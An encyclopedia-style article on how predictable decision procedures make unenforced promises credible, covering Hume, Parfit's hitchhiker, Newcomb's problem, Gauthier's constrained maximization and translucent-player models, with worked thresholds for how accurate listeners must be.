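# Predictable decision procedures and the credibility of promises

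## Promises that nothing enforces

A promise is credible when the listener has good reason to expect the promisor to keep it. Often the reason is a court, a deposit or a long acquaintance. Without these, the listener has to predict what the promisor will do when breaking the promise would benefit the promisor. That depends on the promisor's decision procedure, the rule or way of reasoning an agent uses to choose what to do in its situation. The listener may be able to discern much of that procedure or none of it. The problem belongs partly to moral philosophy and partly to decision theory, the formal study of choice, and game theory, the formal study of choices whose outcomes also depend on what others choose.

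The Scottish philosopher David Hume illustrated the problem with two farmers in *Of the obligation of promises* (1740). "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow," one of them reasons. Both would gain by trading a day's labour, but the speaker has no kindness for his neighbour and knows that his neighbour has none for him. He expects that if he helps today, he will get no help tomorrow. So neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests.

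Hume considered whether gratitude could make people repay help when nothing enforces repayment. He thought it a "slender security", especially since a man who helps in order to get something back has not done much of a favour. He also traced the problem to exchanges in which one side has to go first. Two people with their goods in front of them can swap at the same time, but nobody can hand over tomorrow's labour today, or ten bushels of corn that no one has yet measured out.

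### The two-step game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) treats Hume's case as a game in which the players move one after the other. The promisor is the farmer whose corn is ripe today, who wants help now and offers help tomorrow. The listener is his neighbour, who moves first and either relies on the offer and helps, or refuses. If the listener helps, the promisor either repays him or does not.

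The promisor gains G from being trusted and then gives up k by keeping the promise. G is larger than k, or the promisor would have no use for the bargain. Economists study the same structure with money in the "trust game", also called the "investor game". In a small version, the listener has 10 units and may keep them or pass them to the promisor. If the listener passes them on, they are tripled, so the promisor receives 30 and may then send back 20 or nothing. Here G is 30 and k is 20.

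| Outcome | Promisor's gain | In the example | Listener's holding in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener refuses | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Listener helps, promisor repays | G − k | 10 | 20 |
| Listener helps, promisor does not repay | G | 30 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. Once the listener has helped, the promisor chooses between G and G − k, and a promisor that takes the larger payoff at each step keeps all of G. A listener who knows this expects 10 units from refusing and none from helping, and so refuses. The promisor gets nothing instead of the 10 it could have had, and the listener gets 10 instead of 20.

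Making a promise beforehand doesn't change any entry in the table. Hume made much the same point when he argued that words of resolve, on their own, express the motives a person already has without adding a new one. The problem comes from k. If the promisor did better by repaying, the listener could foresee that too and would help without asking for assurance.

It helps to think of the promisor as having a plan for how to respond to the listener. Hume's neighbour could plan to help tomorrow whatever happens, never to help, to help only if he has been helped, or to help only if he has not. A listener who could count on the plan "help if helped" would help at once. But if the listener does help, the neighbour gains by switching to the plan of never helping. In the encyclopedia's analysis, there is only one pair of plans from which neither farmer can gain by switching alone, and under that pair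 nobody helps. So the promisor would like the listener to believe in a plan that the promisor has a reason to abandon once the listener has helped.

### Courts, future dealings and prediction

One remedy is to penalize breaking the promise. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), noticed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right is useful because a company that nobody can sue has no way to bind itself to repay, and so cannot borrow. In the table, the threat of a lawsuit lowers the promisor's payoff in the bottom row. Once that penalty exceeds k, even a purely self-interested promisor repays, so the listener doesn't need to know anything about its character.

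When no court will enforce a promise, the parties may try to bind themselves, but Schelling's examples show how awkward this can be. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to ruin it. Even a willing enforcer must be able to observe whether a promise was kept. A man who sells his vote in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so the buyer may have to pay him based on the election result instead.

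Hume's own remedy was the promisor's interest in future dealings. The neighbour returns the service because he wants another one next year, from the same farmer or from others who have heard how he behaved. Hume treats the words "I promise" as a convention by which a speaker exposes himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks his word. Schelling added a technique for cases where the parties would not otherwise deal with each other again. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each is tempted to let the other give first and then keep his own money. If they split the gift into many small instalments and take turns, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each would lose the rest of the bargain by cheating.

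The prospect of future dealings gives the promisor no reason to keep a promise in the last exchange. If both sides know which exchange is the last, the listener should therefore refuse it. The exchange before it then has no future worth protecting either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. People do not seem to follow this reasoning all the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that players in long games of known length behave much like players in games of uncertain length until the final few rounds. Still, the argument is strong for a single exchange between strangers who will not meet again and whom nobody is watching.

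Even when nothing enforces a promise, the listener may be able to predict how the promisor will decide. Unlike a lawsuit or a reputation, prediction doesn't change the payoffs. Once the listener has helped, the promisor still gets G by breaking the promise and G − k by keeping it. A listener that helps anyway does so because it has some reason to think this promisor is the kind that will take G − k. The philosophical literature on credible promises is largely about this case, and its standard example removes courts and future dealings so that only prediction can make the promise credible.

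### The driver in the desert

The example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers a large reward for a lift home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. Parfit calls the man "never self-denying", meaning that he may act on all sorts of desires but never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He is also transparent, so a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he tries to deceive.

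Parfit stipulates that once the man is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying. In real life, the stranger would know where he lives, which might give him a reason to pay. The man knows that he never does what is worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. He cannot hide this from the stranger, who leaves him in the desert for the night. If he had been trustworthy, which for Parfit means disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him, he would have got the lift.

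Parfit considers the obvious objection that the man could decide, there by the roadside, that he will pay. The decision would be good for him, since the stranger would see it and drive him home. Parfit answers that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man can make the decision, he must believe that he will not always be someone who is never self-denying, and Parfit also assumes that he would believe this only if it were true.

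That last assumption matters more than it appears to. A blush shows what a man thinks now, but the stranger needs to know what he will do in a few hours. The stranger can infer this from the blush only if the man predicts himself correctly. Someone who sincerely expects to pay, then finds at his front door that he would rather not, would pass any test of sincerity and still leave the stranger unpaid. People deceive themselves in this way often enough that it would be a mistake to equate honesty about one's intentions with reliability.

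Decision theorists mostly know the case from a later version called "Parfit's hitchhiker". Academian and Heighn, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, take its wording from a 2009 blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Timeless Decision Theory*. In this version the traveller is dying of thirst, so if the driver refuses to take him he will lose his life rather than a night's sleep. The price of the ride is $100, which he would have to withdraw from a cash machine in town. Both parties are perfectly selfish, so the driver will not rescue anyone out of pity. The driver is Paul Ekman, who can detect lies from tiny facial movements. The traveller says he will pay, but Ekman tells him he is lying and drives off.

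The change of rescuer matters most. In Parfit's version, the promisor is transparent because of a peculiarity of his own, a tendency to blush. In Yudkowsky's, the transparency comes from the listener's skill, which can vary in degree. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) specify that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, the fare is $1,000, and the traveller counts death as a loss of $1,000,000. In the notation above, G is $1,000,000 and k is $1,000. Because G is so much larger than k, even a driver who is mediocre at detecting lies might give the traveller a reason to be the kind of person who pays.

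### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is closely related to the hitchhiker's. An agent may take two boxes or only one of them. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would take both. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she has been right 99% of the time. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box, yet agents who take only the opaque box nearly always get the million, while those who take both nearly always get only $1,000.

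Promising to repay a driver also has this structure, except that the traveller already knows the driver believed him when he reaches the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore match the hitchhiker's problem to Gary Drescher's variant, in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million before choosing whether to leave the $1,000 behind. The likeness is limited, because Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes according to a fixed rule, while a driver wants to be paid and has to judge whether stopping is worth the risk.

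Philosophers use these problems to distinguish theories of rational choice that agree almost everywhere else. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act whose effects from now on are best. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act that would be the best news, given all it already knows. Under policy-based theories, such as functional and updateless decision theory, it chooses the procedure or plan with the best results, including its effects on anyone who predicts it. The theories disagree only when something, such as a listener's forecast, is correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it. Their defenders have long disputed whether repaying is rational once the traveller is safe in town.

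### Predictable and trustworthy

Being more predictable would not have helped Parfit's driver. The stranger left him in the desert because he already knew the driver would break his promise. A notorious cheat is in the same position, since everybody can predict that he will cheat.

Call a promisor a keeper if its procedure leads it to keep the promise, and a breaker if its procedure leads it to break the promise once it has the benefit. Whether others can read the procedure is a separate matter. Game theorists, borrowing a word from the philosopher David Gauthier, call an agent transparent if others can read it with certainty, translucent if they can read it better than chance but with some error, and opaque if they cannot read it at all. A transparent keeper gets the lift and pays for it, ending with G − k, while a transparent breaker gets nothing. An opaque breaker does best if the driver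 is willing to trust people he cannot read, since it collects G and pays nothing. An opaque keeper may be left to die in the desert because the driver cannot tell it from a breaker.

A promise with nothing else behind it needs a promiser who is at least somewhat trustworthy, and readable enough for the listener to tell. People who keep their promises have good reason to want listeners who judge character well, while people who break them would prefer listeners who judge it poorly or are in a hurry.

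Being able to predict what someone will do does not by itself give you a claim on them. Hume argued that two people who had never lived in society could not bind themselves to each other even if each could see directly into the other's mind, because obligation comes from a shared convention and not from any mental act that a mind-reader might observe. One can accept the narrower point about prediction without accepting his account of obligation.

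People are not fully transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as at least translucent, because we often predict one another successfully. It suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act. A driver will sometimes take a translucent promise-keeper for a liar and sometimes believe a translucent promise-breaker. Which of the two does better over many such meetings depends on how often drivers make each mistake and on how large G is relative to k.

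## How accurate prediction must be before keeping promises pays

The driver in the desert needs some way to tell whether the traveller will pay, such as glancing at his face or questioning him for ten minutes. Suppose he gives a lift to everyone who passes his test and no one else. Let h be the chance that a promise-keeper passes, and f the chance that a promise-breaker passes. A perfect test has h = 1 and f = 0, and a useless test has h = f.

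A keeper that passes gains G and later pays k. If it fails, it gains nothing but has no promise to keep either, so it ends with 0. On average a keeper expects h(G − k). A breaker that passes holds on to the whole of G, so it expects fG. Keepers do better than breakers when h(G − k) is larger than fG, which is the same as

h/f > G/(G − k).

The right-hand side is what a breaker gains from a successful promise divided by what a keeper gains from one. If breakers gain twice as much each time, keepers have to succeed more than twice as often to gain more overall.

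Suppose G = 100 and k = 40. A keeper makes 60 whenever a listener trusts it and a breaker makes 100, so keeping pays only if h is more than 1.67 times f. If the listener judges keepers and breakers with the same accuracy a, then h = a and f = 1 − a. Keeping then pays when 60a > 100(1 − a), so the accuracy must exceed 62.5%. For any G and k, it must exceed G/(2G − k).

| Case | G | k | h/f must exceed | Accuracy must exceed, if both errors are equally common |
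|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan of 100, worth 110 to the borrower | 110 | 100 | 11 | 91.7% |
| Trust game | 30 | 20 | 3 | 75% |
| Worked example | 100 | 40 | 1.67 | 62.5% |
| Desert rescue | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 50.03% |

The last row uses Yudkowsky and Soares's figures for the traveller dying of thirst. Even a driver who predicts correctly 51% of the time is accurate enough, since a traveller who keeps promises would expect 509,490 and one who breaks them 490,000. At the 99% accuracy Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the figures are 989,010 and 10,000.

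Ordinary credit is far less favourable to promise-keepers than the desert rescue, because a borrower who repays a loan hands back most of what he got. For borrowers to do better by repaying than by defaulting, lenders would have to predict extremely accurately who will repay, which helps explain why they ask for collateral.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Few listeners make both errors equally often. With G at 100 and k at 40, a trusting driver who believes 95% of keepers and 60% of breakers would judge 67.5% of them correctly if he met equal numbers of each. That is above the 62.5% in the table, yet keepers expect 57 from him and breakers expect 60. A suspicious driver who believes only 10% of keepers and 2% of breakers would be right 54% of the time, but keepers expect 6 from him and breakers expect 2.

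So the ratio of h to f determines which procedure does better, and a listener can improve the ratio by becoming harder to convince. But keepers would all rather meet the trusting driver, because the suspicious one leaves nine in ten of them by the roadside.

Getting better at recognizing keepers may not be enough to make keeping pay. Since h cannot exceed 1, keeping can pay only if f is below (G − k)/G, which is 60% in this example. If a listener believes more than six breakers in ten, breaking is the better policy, even if he never doubts a keeper. In the loan example, the limit is one breaker in eleven.

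All of this assumes that the listener trusts every traveller who passes. A listener who knows that most travellers would break their promises may refuse even those who pass, which changes both expectations. The comparison also does not settle whether a traveller who is already safe in town has any reason to pay.

### Only some cues count

The comparison gives a promisor a reason to be a keeper only if h and f describe that same promisor under each of the two procedures. A driver might stop for every stranded traveller because he knows that most of them pay, or he might choose those with a clean shirt and an honest-looking face. Neither habit depends on how a particular traveller decides, so that traveller would get a lift equally often as a keeper or as a breaker. Then h = f, and he loses k each time he keeps a promise and gains nothing from being a keeper.

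A cue can be accurate and still have this defect. Suppose 1,000 people travel the desert road, half of them keepers. Five hundred wear the badge of a religious order, and 400 of them are keepers, as are 100 of the 500 without a badge. A driver who stops for badges picks up 80% of all keepers and 20% of all breakers. The ratio is 4, far above 1.67, and with G = 100 and k = 40, keepers average 48 and breakers 20. But a traveller who wears the badge gets his lift whether or not he is going to pay. He ends with 60 as a keeper and 100 as a breaker, so the driver's accuracy gives him no reason to be a keeper.

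The traveller's chance of a lift must depend on his decision procedure. A blush is the right kind of evidence if it comes from his knowing that he will not pay. His reasoning about a hypothetical case also qualifies if he would reason the same way at the cash machine, and his past conduct qualifies if he still decides as he did then.

Breakers will copy any cue that listeners rely on if they can, and every successful copy raises f. They can buy a badge, but it is harder to fake a blush or an hour's conversation about what people owe to strangers.

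### A predictor that works one time in ten

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* that an agent should take even a fallible predictor into account, although people sometimes think the agent might as well assume that it is facing one of the predictor's mistakes. He uses the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and supposes that the predictor is perfect 10% of the time and that its predictions are otherwise "random and uncorrelated with you". Critch concludes that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind, because 10% of $1,000,000 is still much more than $1,000.

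The full calculation gives the same result as Critch's. Suppose "random" means that the predictor tosses a fair coin. An agent that always leaves the $1,000 finds the million whenever the prediction is perfect and half the time when it is random, so its probability of finding the million is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and its expected payoff is $550,000. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the million only when a random prediction is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it expects $450,000 plus the $1,000, or $451,000. The difference is $99,000, which is Critch's 10% of a million less the $1,000, and it would be the same if the coin were biased.

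Critch then applies the lesson to people. Someone who talks to you and gives you a great opportunity, hoping you won't exploit it, has some chance of understanding how you would behave. He thinks you have more reason to be loyal the more valuable the opportunity was and the better the other person understood you.

The size of k also matters. With h = 0.55 and f = 0.45, the ratio is 1.22, so keeping pays only if k is less than about 18% of G. In the desert, k is 0.1% of G, so a driver like Critch's predictor gives the traveller ample reason to be a keeper. But with G = 100 and k = 40, a keeper would expect 33 from the same driver, while a breaker would expect 45.

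For promises, unlike for Critch's boxes, the result also depends on what the listener does when it cannot read the promisor. Suppose the driver cannot read the traveller 90% of the time and drives on whenever he can't. Then h is 0.1 and f is 0, and the traveller does better by keeping his promise whenever k is smaller than G. If the driver instead stops for everybody he cannot read, h is 1 and f is 0.9, and the traveller does better by keeping his promise only if k is below 10% of G. The driver reads people equally well in both cases, but a promisor has more reason to be a keeper when a listener who cannot read it will refuse.

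### When each side has to read the other

In the desert case, only the traveller makes a promise, and the driver has to judge it. In many bargains, both sides make promises and neither can wait to see what the other does. For example, two traders might agree to leave goods for each other at different places on the same night. Each would do better to collect and leave nothing, whatever the other does, but both prefer an exchange to no exchange. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where leaving the goods is "cooperating" and leaving nothing is "defecting".

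In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared how two sorts of agent would fare in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximizer always takes the act that benefits it most at the time, so it defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even though defecting would benefit it more, and defects against everyone else. The economist Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, stresses that each agent in Gauthier's argument takes the dispositions of others as fixed and asks which disposition would serve it best.

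A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get u″ each and two defectors get u′ each, where 0 < u′ < u″ < 1. A share r of the population consists of constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, with probability q it mistakes the other for a constrained maximizer and cooperates, getting 0 while the other gets 1. Otherwise both defect.

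Everyone can count on u′ as a starting point. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ over this when it meets a fellow and they recognize each other, which happens with probability rp. It loses u′ when a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. So it expects

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ when it meets a constrained maximizer and exploits it, with probability rq, and never loses anything. It expects

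u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint pays when the first sum is larger than the second. Subtracting u′ from both, moving the exploitation loss to the right, and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right is the hitchhiker's threshold written with different symbols. A successful breaker gains 1 − u′, which is G, and a successful keeper gains u″ − u′, which is G − k, both measured from the payoff u′ that everyone gets without cooperation. The second term is new, and appears because a constrained maximizer faces the listener's problem as well as the promisor's, and loses something whenever it trusts the wrong agent. This term grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

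With u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r, so p/q must exceed 1 + 1/r.

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

Suppose that constrained maximizers recognize each other 90% of the time and are deceived by a straightforward maximizer 20% of the time, so that p/q is 4.5. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer expects 0.45 and a straightforward one 0.40. If only a fifth is constrained, they expect 0.34 and 0.36. The two types do equally well when r, the constrained share of the population, is 2/7, or about 29%. Agents who copy whoever is doing best will adopt constraint above this share and abandon it below, making it even less profitable for the remaining constrained maximizers.

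Sugden therefore reads Gauthier as showing that constraint is better if agents can read each other well enough and enough of them are already constrained. Gauthier admitted that "in a world of Fooles it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer", Fooles being straightforward maximizers, but he thought that real people live among reasonably just persons and can read one another fairly well. Sugden calls these "informal speculations", and he sees signs of stress in an argument that begins with perfectly rational actors in an abstract game and ends by relying on facts about real people. The table supports his point that the argument depends on such facts. When nearly everyone in a group is constrained, constrained maximizers can be quite poor judges of character, but the first few in a mostly unconstrained group need to be almost infallible.

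In an essay that preceded the book, Gauthier made a stronger claim, that a constrained maximizer must expect to do better than a straightforward one because only the constrained maximizer has some chance of making and carrying out an agreement. Joseph Heath points out in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) that this is a mistake, because the chance has to be good enough to outweigh the losses from occasional exploitation. Heath's simple condition is that the probability of detecting a straightforward maximizer, multiplied by the payoff from cooperation, must exceed the payoff from mutual defection. With the payoffs in the table, this requires detecting more than half of straightforward maximizers.

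He also thinks that each player's ability to detect dispositions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know about it, and so on. A constrained maximizer that can recognize its own kind will still hesitate if it doubts that the other player can recognize it.

### Mistakes among constrained maximizers

The formula omits the case in which only one of two constrained maximizers recognizes the other. The agent that recognizes its partner cooperates, but the partner defects and so exploits it by accident. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) amends Gauthier's model to allow for this case and also examines which values p and q can take together.

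Suppose each constrained maximizer independently recognizes another with probability s, and mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one with probability q. Two constrained maximizers then recognize each other with probability s², which is well below s unless s is close to 1. At s = 0.8, they recognize each other only 64% of the time, and in another 32% of meetings one accidentally exploits the other.

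With payoffs of 1/3 and 2/3, these accidents count in favor of constraint. An accidental exploitation gives 1 to one party and 0 to the other, an average of 1/2, whereas two agents who both defect get 1/3 each. If we include the accidents, a meeting between two constrained maximizers is worth 1/3 + s/3 to each on average, and constraint pays when s/q exceeds 1 + 1/r. The bound is the same as before, but the numerator is now the chance that one agent recognizes another, which is easier to achieve than mutual recognition. If u′ were above 1/2, accidents would be worse than mutual defection and would make constraint harder to sustain.

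The same assumption shows why p and q cannot vary freely. If agents cannot tell the two sorts apart, s = q, and being more trusting in general does not raise s/q above 1. In a mixed population with these payoffs, the bound is always higher than 2, so constraint loses, just as keeping promises loses when h = f.

Franssen objects more basically that Gauthier's argument can apply only to one rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The newcomer can take the formula's value of r as given because the others are not choosing. If everyone is rational and all choose a disposition at once, their choices will determine r, and each has to predict it before deciding. When p/q is 4.5, the population is stable if everyone chooses constraint and also if nobody does, and they cannot tell from the formula which to expect.

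### Changes of plan that leak

So far the listener has been reading a settled procedure. In another model of translucent agents, an agent has a plan, considers changing it, and believes that others may notice the change in time to respond. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2018, first version 2013), by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, develops this idea with the example of two large firms that must each decide whether to sue the other.

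In Halpern and Pass's example, each of two firms gains a small reward, say $1 million, by suing the other, and being sued costs a lot, say $20 million. Each firm is $1 million better off suing whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But each must first discuss the decision with its board, and board members sometimes leak. If a firm believes that its rival would respond to a leaked plan by suing, then suing gains it $1 million for certain but risks $20 million, which is a bad plan if the chance of a leak is above 5%. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

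Ordinary game theory excludes this reasoning because it compares a player's strategies while holding everyone else's fixed. Halpern and Pass instead give the player a belief, for each strategy she might switch to, about what the others would do if she switched. She is rational if she expects her present strategy to do at least as well as any alternative, given what she believes the others would do in each case.

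They then ask which strategies players could use if everyone is rational in this sense, everyone believes that the others would remain rational even if she herself switched strategies, everyone believes that the others believe this, and so on without end. Their main theorem is that these are exactly the strategies that survive a process of elimination. They call a strategy "minimax dominated" if its best possible payoff is worse than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. The process removes all such strategies for every player, then repeats with those that remain until no more can be removed.

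Repeating the procedure can matter a great deal. In one game, two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the smaller of the two numbers, and whoever named the larger one gets an extra half. A player who names 1 gets at most 1, while a player who names any other number gets at least 1.5, so both players rule out 1. Once 1 is ruled out, a player who names 2 gets at most 2, and one who names a higher number gets at least 2.5, so both rule out 2 as well. After nine rounds, only 10 is left.

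In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, neither strategy is eliminated. Cooperation survives because its best payoff, u″, which a player gets when the other also cooperates, is higher than defection's worst payoff, u′. A player can rationally cooperate if she believes that the other will cooperate as things stand but would defect if she defected. If players are opaque, so that a switch by one changes neither the strategies nor the beliefs of the others, the standard result applies instead of the theorem, and only defection survives.

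This supports cooperation only weakly, because Halpern and Pass show that some beliefs would justify it but don't require those beliefs to be true. A player might be convinced that her every thought shows on her face when nobody can read her at all.

### How likely the leak has to be

Capraro and Halpern (2016) express the idea as a quantitative condition in *Translucent Players*. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate expects the other to cooperate with probability β. He also believes that if he switches to defection, the other will notice with probability α and defect as well.

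If he cooperates, he pays c for certain and receives b with probability β, so he expects βb − c. If he switches, he saves c, but the chance that the other cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β, so he expects (1 − α)βb. In the full version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern prove that cooperating is the better or equal choice exactly when

αβb ≥ c.

The left-hand side is what he expects to lose by switching. He loses b only if the other player would have cooperated and notices the switch. If the benefit is three times the cost, α times β must be at least a third. A player who expects cooperation 80% of the time therefore needs to believe that the other would notice a switch about 42% of the time. One who expects cooperation half the time needs 67%, and one who expects it less than a third of the time should defect even if the other would always notice.

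The hitchhiker's threshold has almost the same form. When a traveller switches from keeping promises to breaking them, the chance of a lift falls from h to f, a proportional fall of α = 1 − f/h. Keeping does at least as well as breaking when α ≥ k/G. This condition doesn't include β because a traveller whom the driver refuses never pays the fare, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma bears the cost of cooperating even if the other defects. With a cost of 40 and a benefit of 100, a promisor who moves second needs an α of at least 0.4, while a player who moves at the same time as the other, and thinks the other has an even chance of cooperating, needs at least 0.8.

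The two cases are similar but differ in timing. Capraro and Halpern's player fears that the other will notice his change of plan and still have time to defect. A traveller deciding at the roadside whether to cheat is in that position. By the time he reaches the cash machine, the driver has already given him the lift, so he can't lose it even if the driver notices a change of mind. For a decision made at that point α is zero, and αβb ≥ c fails for any positive cost. The h and f of the earlier calculation cover his whole decision procedure, including what it will lead him to do at the machine. The driver's test can therefore reward a traveller who keeps his promise, even though fear of being noticed gives him no reason to pay once he is at the machine.

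Capraro and Halpern intend their condition mainly to explain behaviour. It fits the finding that people cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when the benefit of cooperation is larger, and less when its cost is larger. But many of these experiments pair strangers who play once, anonymously, over computers, so the players cannot see signs such as blushing. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where the beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". They cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They also cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous and less likely to drop litter, perhaps because the eyes made them feel easier to read.

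So α is how readable the player believes his own face to be, and it may be well above the rate at which anyone could catch him. Someone with an inflated α will cooperate in cases where he could have defected unnoticed and gained, and his partners benefit from his mistake. But for a promisor deciding what kind of agent to be, the relevant figures are the true h and f, which depend on how accurate listeners actually are.

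## When the listener also reasons about the odds

So far the driver has trusted every traveller who passes his test. A more careful driver would also ask how many people on this road keep their promises. If hardly any do, most of those who pass will be promise-breakers who passed by luck.

### What a passed test is worth

Let r be the share of keepers among the promisors a listener might meet. Keepers who pass make up a share rh of all meetings, and breakers who pass make up (1 − r)f. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a promisor who has passed is a keeper:

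rh/[rh + (1 − r)f].

Suppose keepers pass 80% of the time and breakers 30%. If half of travellers are keepers, out of every 100 travellers, 40 are keepers who pass and 15 are breakers who pass. Someone who passes is therefore a keeper with probability 40/55, or 0.73. If only a fifth are keepers, the numbers are 16 and 24, and the probability falls to 0.40.

In the trust game, the listener gains 10 if the promisor repays and loses 10 if he doesn't, so he should trust anyone who is more likely than not to repay. He would trust a traveller who passes in the first population and refuse one who passes in the other, even if it were the same honest traveller with the same face and the same answers.

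| Share of keepers | Chance that a promisor who passes is a keeper | Chance that one who fails is a keeper | With equal stakes, the listener trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.03 | nobody |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.07 | nobody |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.22 | those who pass |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.53 | everybody |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.72 | everybody |

If the listener stands to gain x from a kept promise and lose y from a broken one, he should trust a promisor who passes when

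h/f > (y/x) × (1 − r)/r.

The ratio h/f must now be high enough for the listener to act on a pass, as well as exceeding G/(G − k) so that keeping the promise leaves the promisor better off. Someone who lends 100 at 10% interest risks 100 to gain 10. Using the test above, he should lend to a borrower who passes only where at least 79% of all borrowers repay.

With equal stakes, this test changes the listener's decision only if between 27% and 78% of promisors are keepers. If G is 100 and k is 40, a keeper in that range can expect 48 and a breaker 30. Above the range, the listener trusts even people who fail the test, so a keeper gets 60 and a breaker gets 100. Below it, the listener trusts nobody, so both get nothing.

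If promisors gradually adopt whichever procedure is doing better, the share of keepers will rise from anywhere in the middle range to about 78% and stay near that level. Any further rise makes listeners careless, which benefits breakers. A population that starts below 27% keepers can't make this climb, because a traveller who would have paid never gets the lift that would show others the benefit of being honest.

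### When honesty makes people stop checking

The economist Robert Frank made the best-known case that trustworthiness can survive in this way. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) argued that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage, even though a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar. He treated people's tastes as developing because they help solve problems that require people to commit to conduct that will later seem unattractive. Someone with a conscience wants to keep his word even when breaking it would benefit him, and if others can see that he has a conscience, they will deal with him.

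In Frank's account in *Passions within Reason* (1988), checking whether someone will keep a promise takes effort. When nearly everyone is honest, checking isn't worth the effort, so people stop checking and promise-breakers do well again. As promise-breakers multiply, checking becomes worthwhile, and the population settles at a mixture of honest people and promise-breakers.

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, work through a similar process in detail using the "indirect evolutionary approach". People choose rationally given their own preferences, which may include a dislike of cheating, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Some people in the model pay for the ability to tell exactly whether a promisor is trustworthy. The rest know only the overall share of keepers.

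Suppose each party gets 4 if the listener refuses and 8 if he trusts a keeper. If he trusts a breaker, the breaker gets 10 and the listener gets nothing. Being able to check lowers the listener's payoff by 1 each time he decides whether to trust.

A listener who cannot check should trust when more than half of promisors are keepers. If 90% are keepers, trusting without checking gives him 7.2 on average, while checking gives him 6.6 after its cost. If only 10% are keepers, he gets 4 by refusing everyone and 3.4 by checking. At an even split, he gets 4 without checking and 5 with it. Checking is worthwhile only when between 25% and 75% of promisors are keepers, and it would never be worthwhile if it cost more than 2.

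In a population where most promisors are keepers, a keeper gets 8 from every listener. A breaker gets 10 from listeners who don't check and 4 from those who do, so keepers do better only if more than a third of listeners check. The population is in balance when 75% are keepers and a third of listeners check. At that point, people who never check do as well as those who do, because the checkers have already held breakers down to a quarter of the population.

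But Güth and his co-authors find that the population does not settle there if the ability to check spreads by the same slow process as honesty. When checkers are rare, breakers spread until checking is worthwhile. Checkers then become common and drive the breakers down, which makes checking wasteful again, so the population circles the balance point without reaching it. The population did converge in earlier models of the trust game, where people decided for themselves whether to buy the information. So the stability of Frank's mixture depends on how quickly listeners can start or stop checking.

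The first few keepers fare better in this model than in Gauthier's. When keepers are a minority, listeners who can't check refuse everybody, and breakers gain nothing extra from those who can, so a keeper does better than a breaker as long as anyone is checking. Gauthier's constrained maximizers lost something whenever they misjudged a partner, whereas a keeper whom nobody trusts loses nothing by being a keeper. But checkers lose money when keepers are very rare, and Güth and colleagues have to assume that new keepers continue to arrive in small numbers.

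### Mimics

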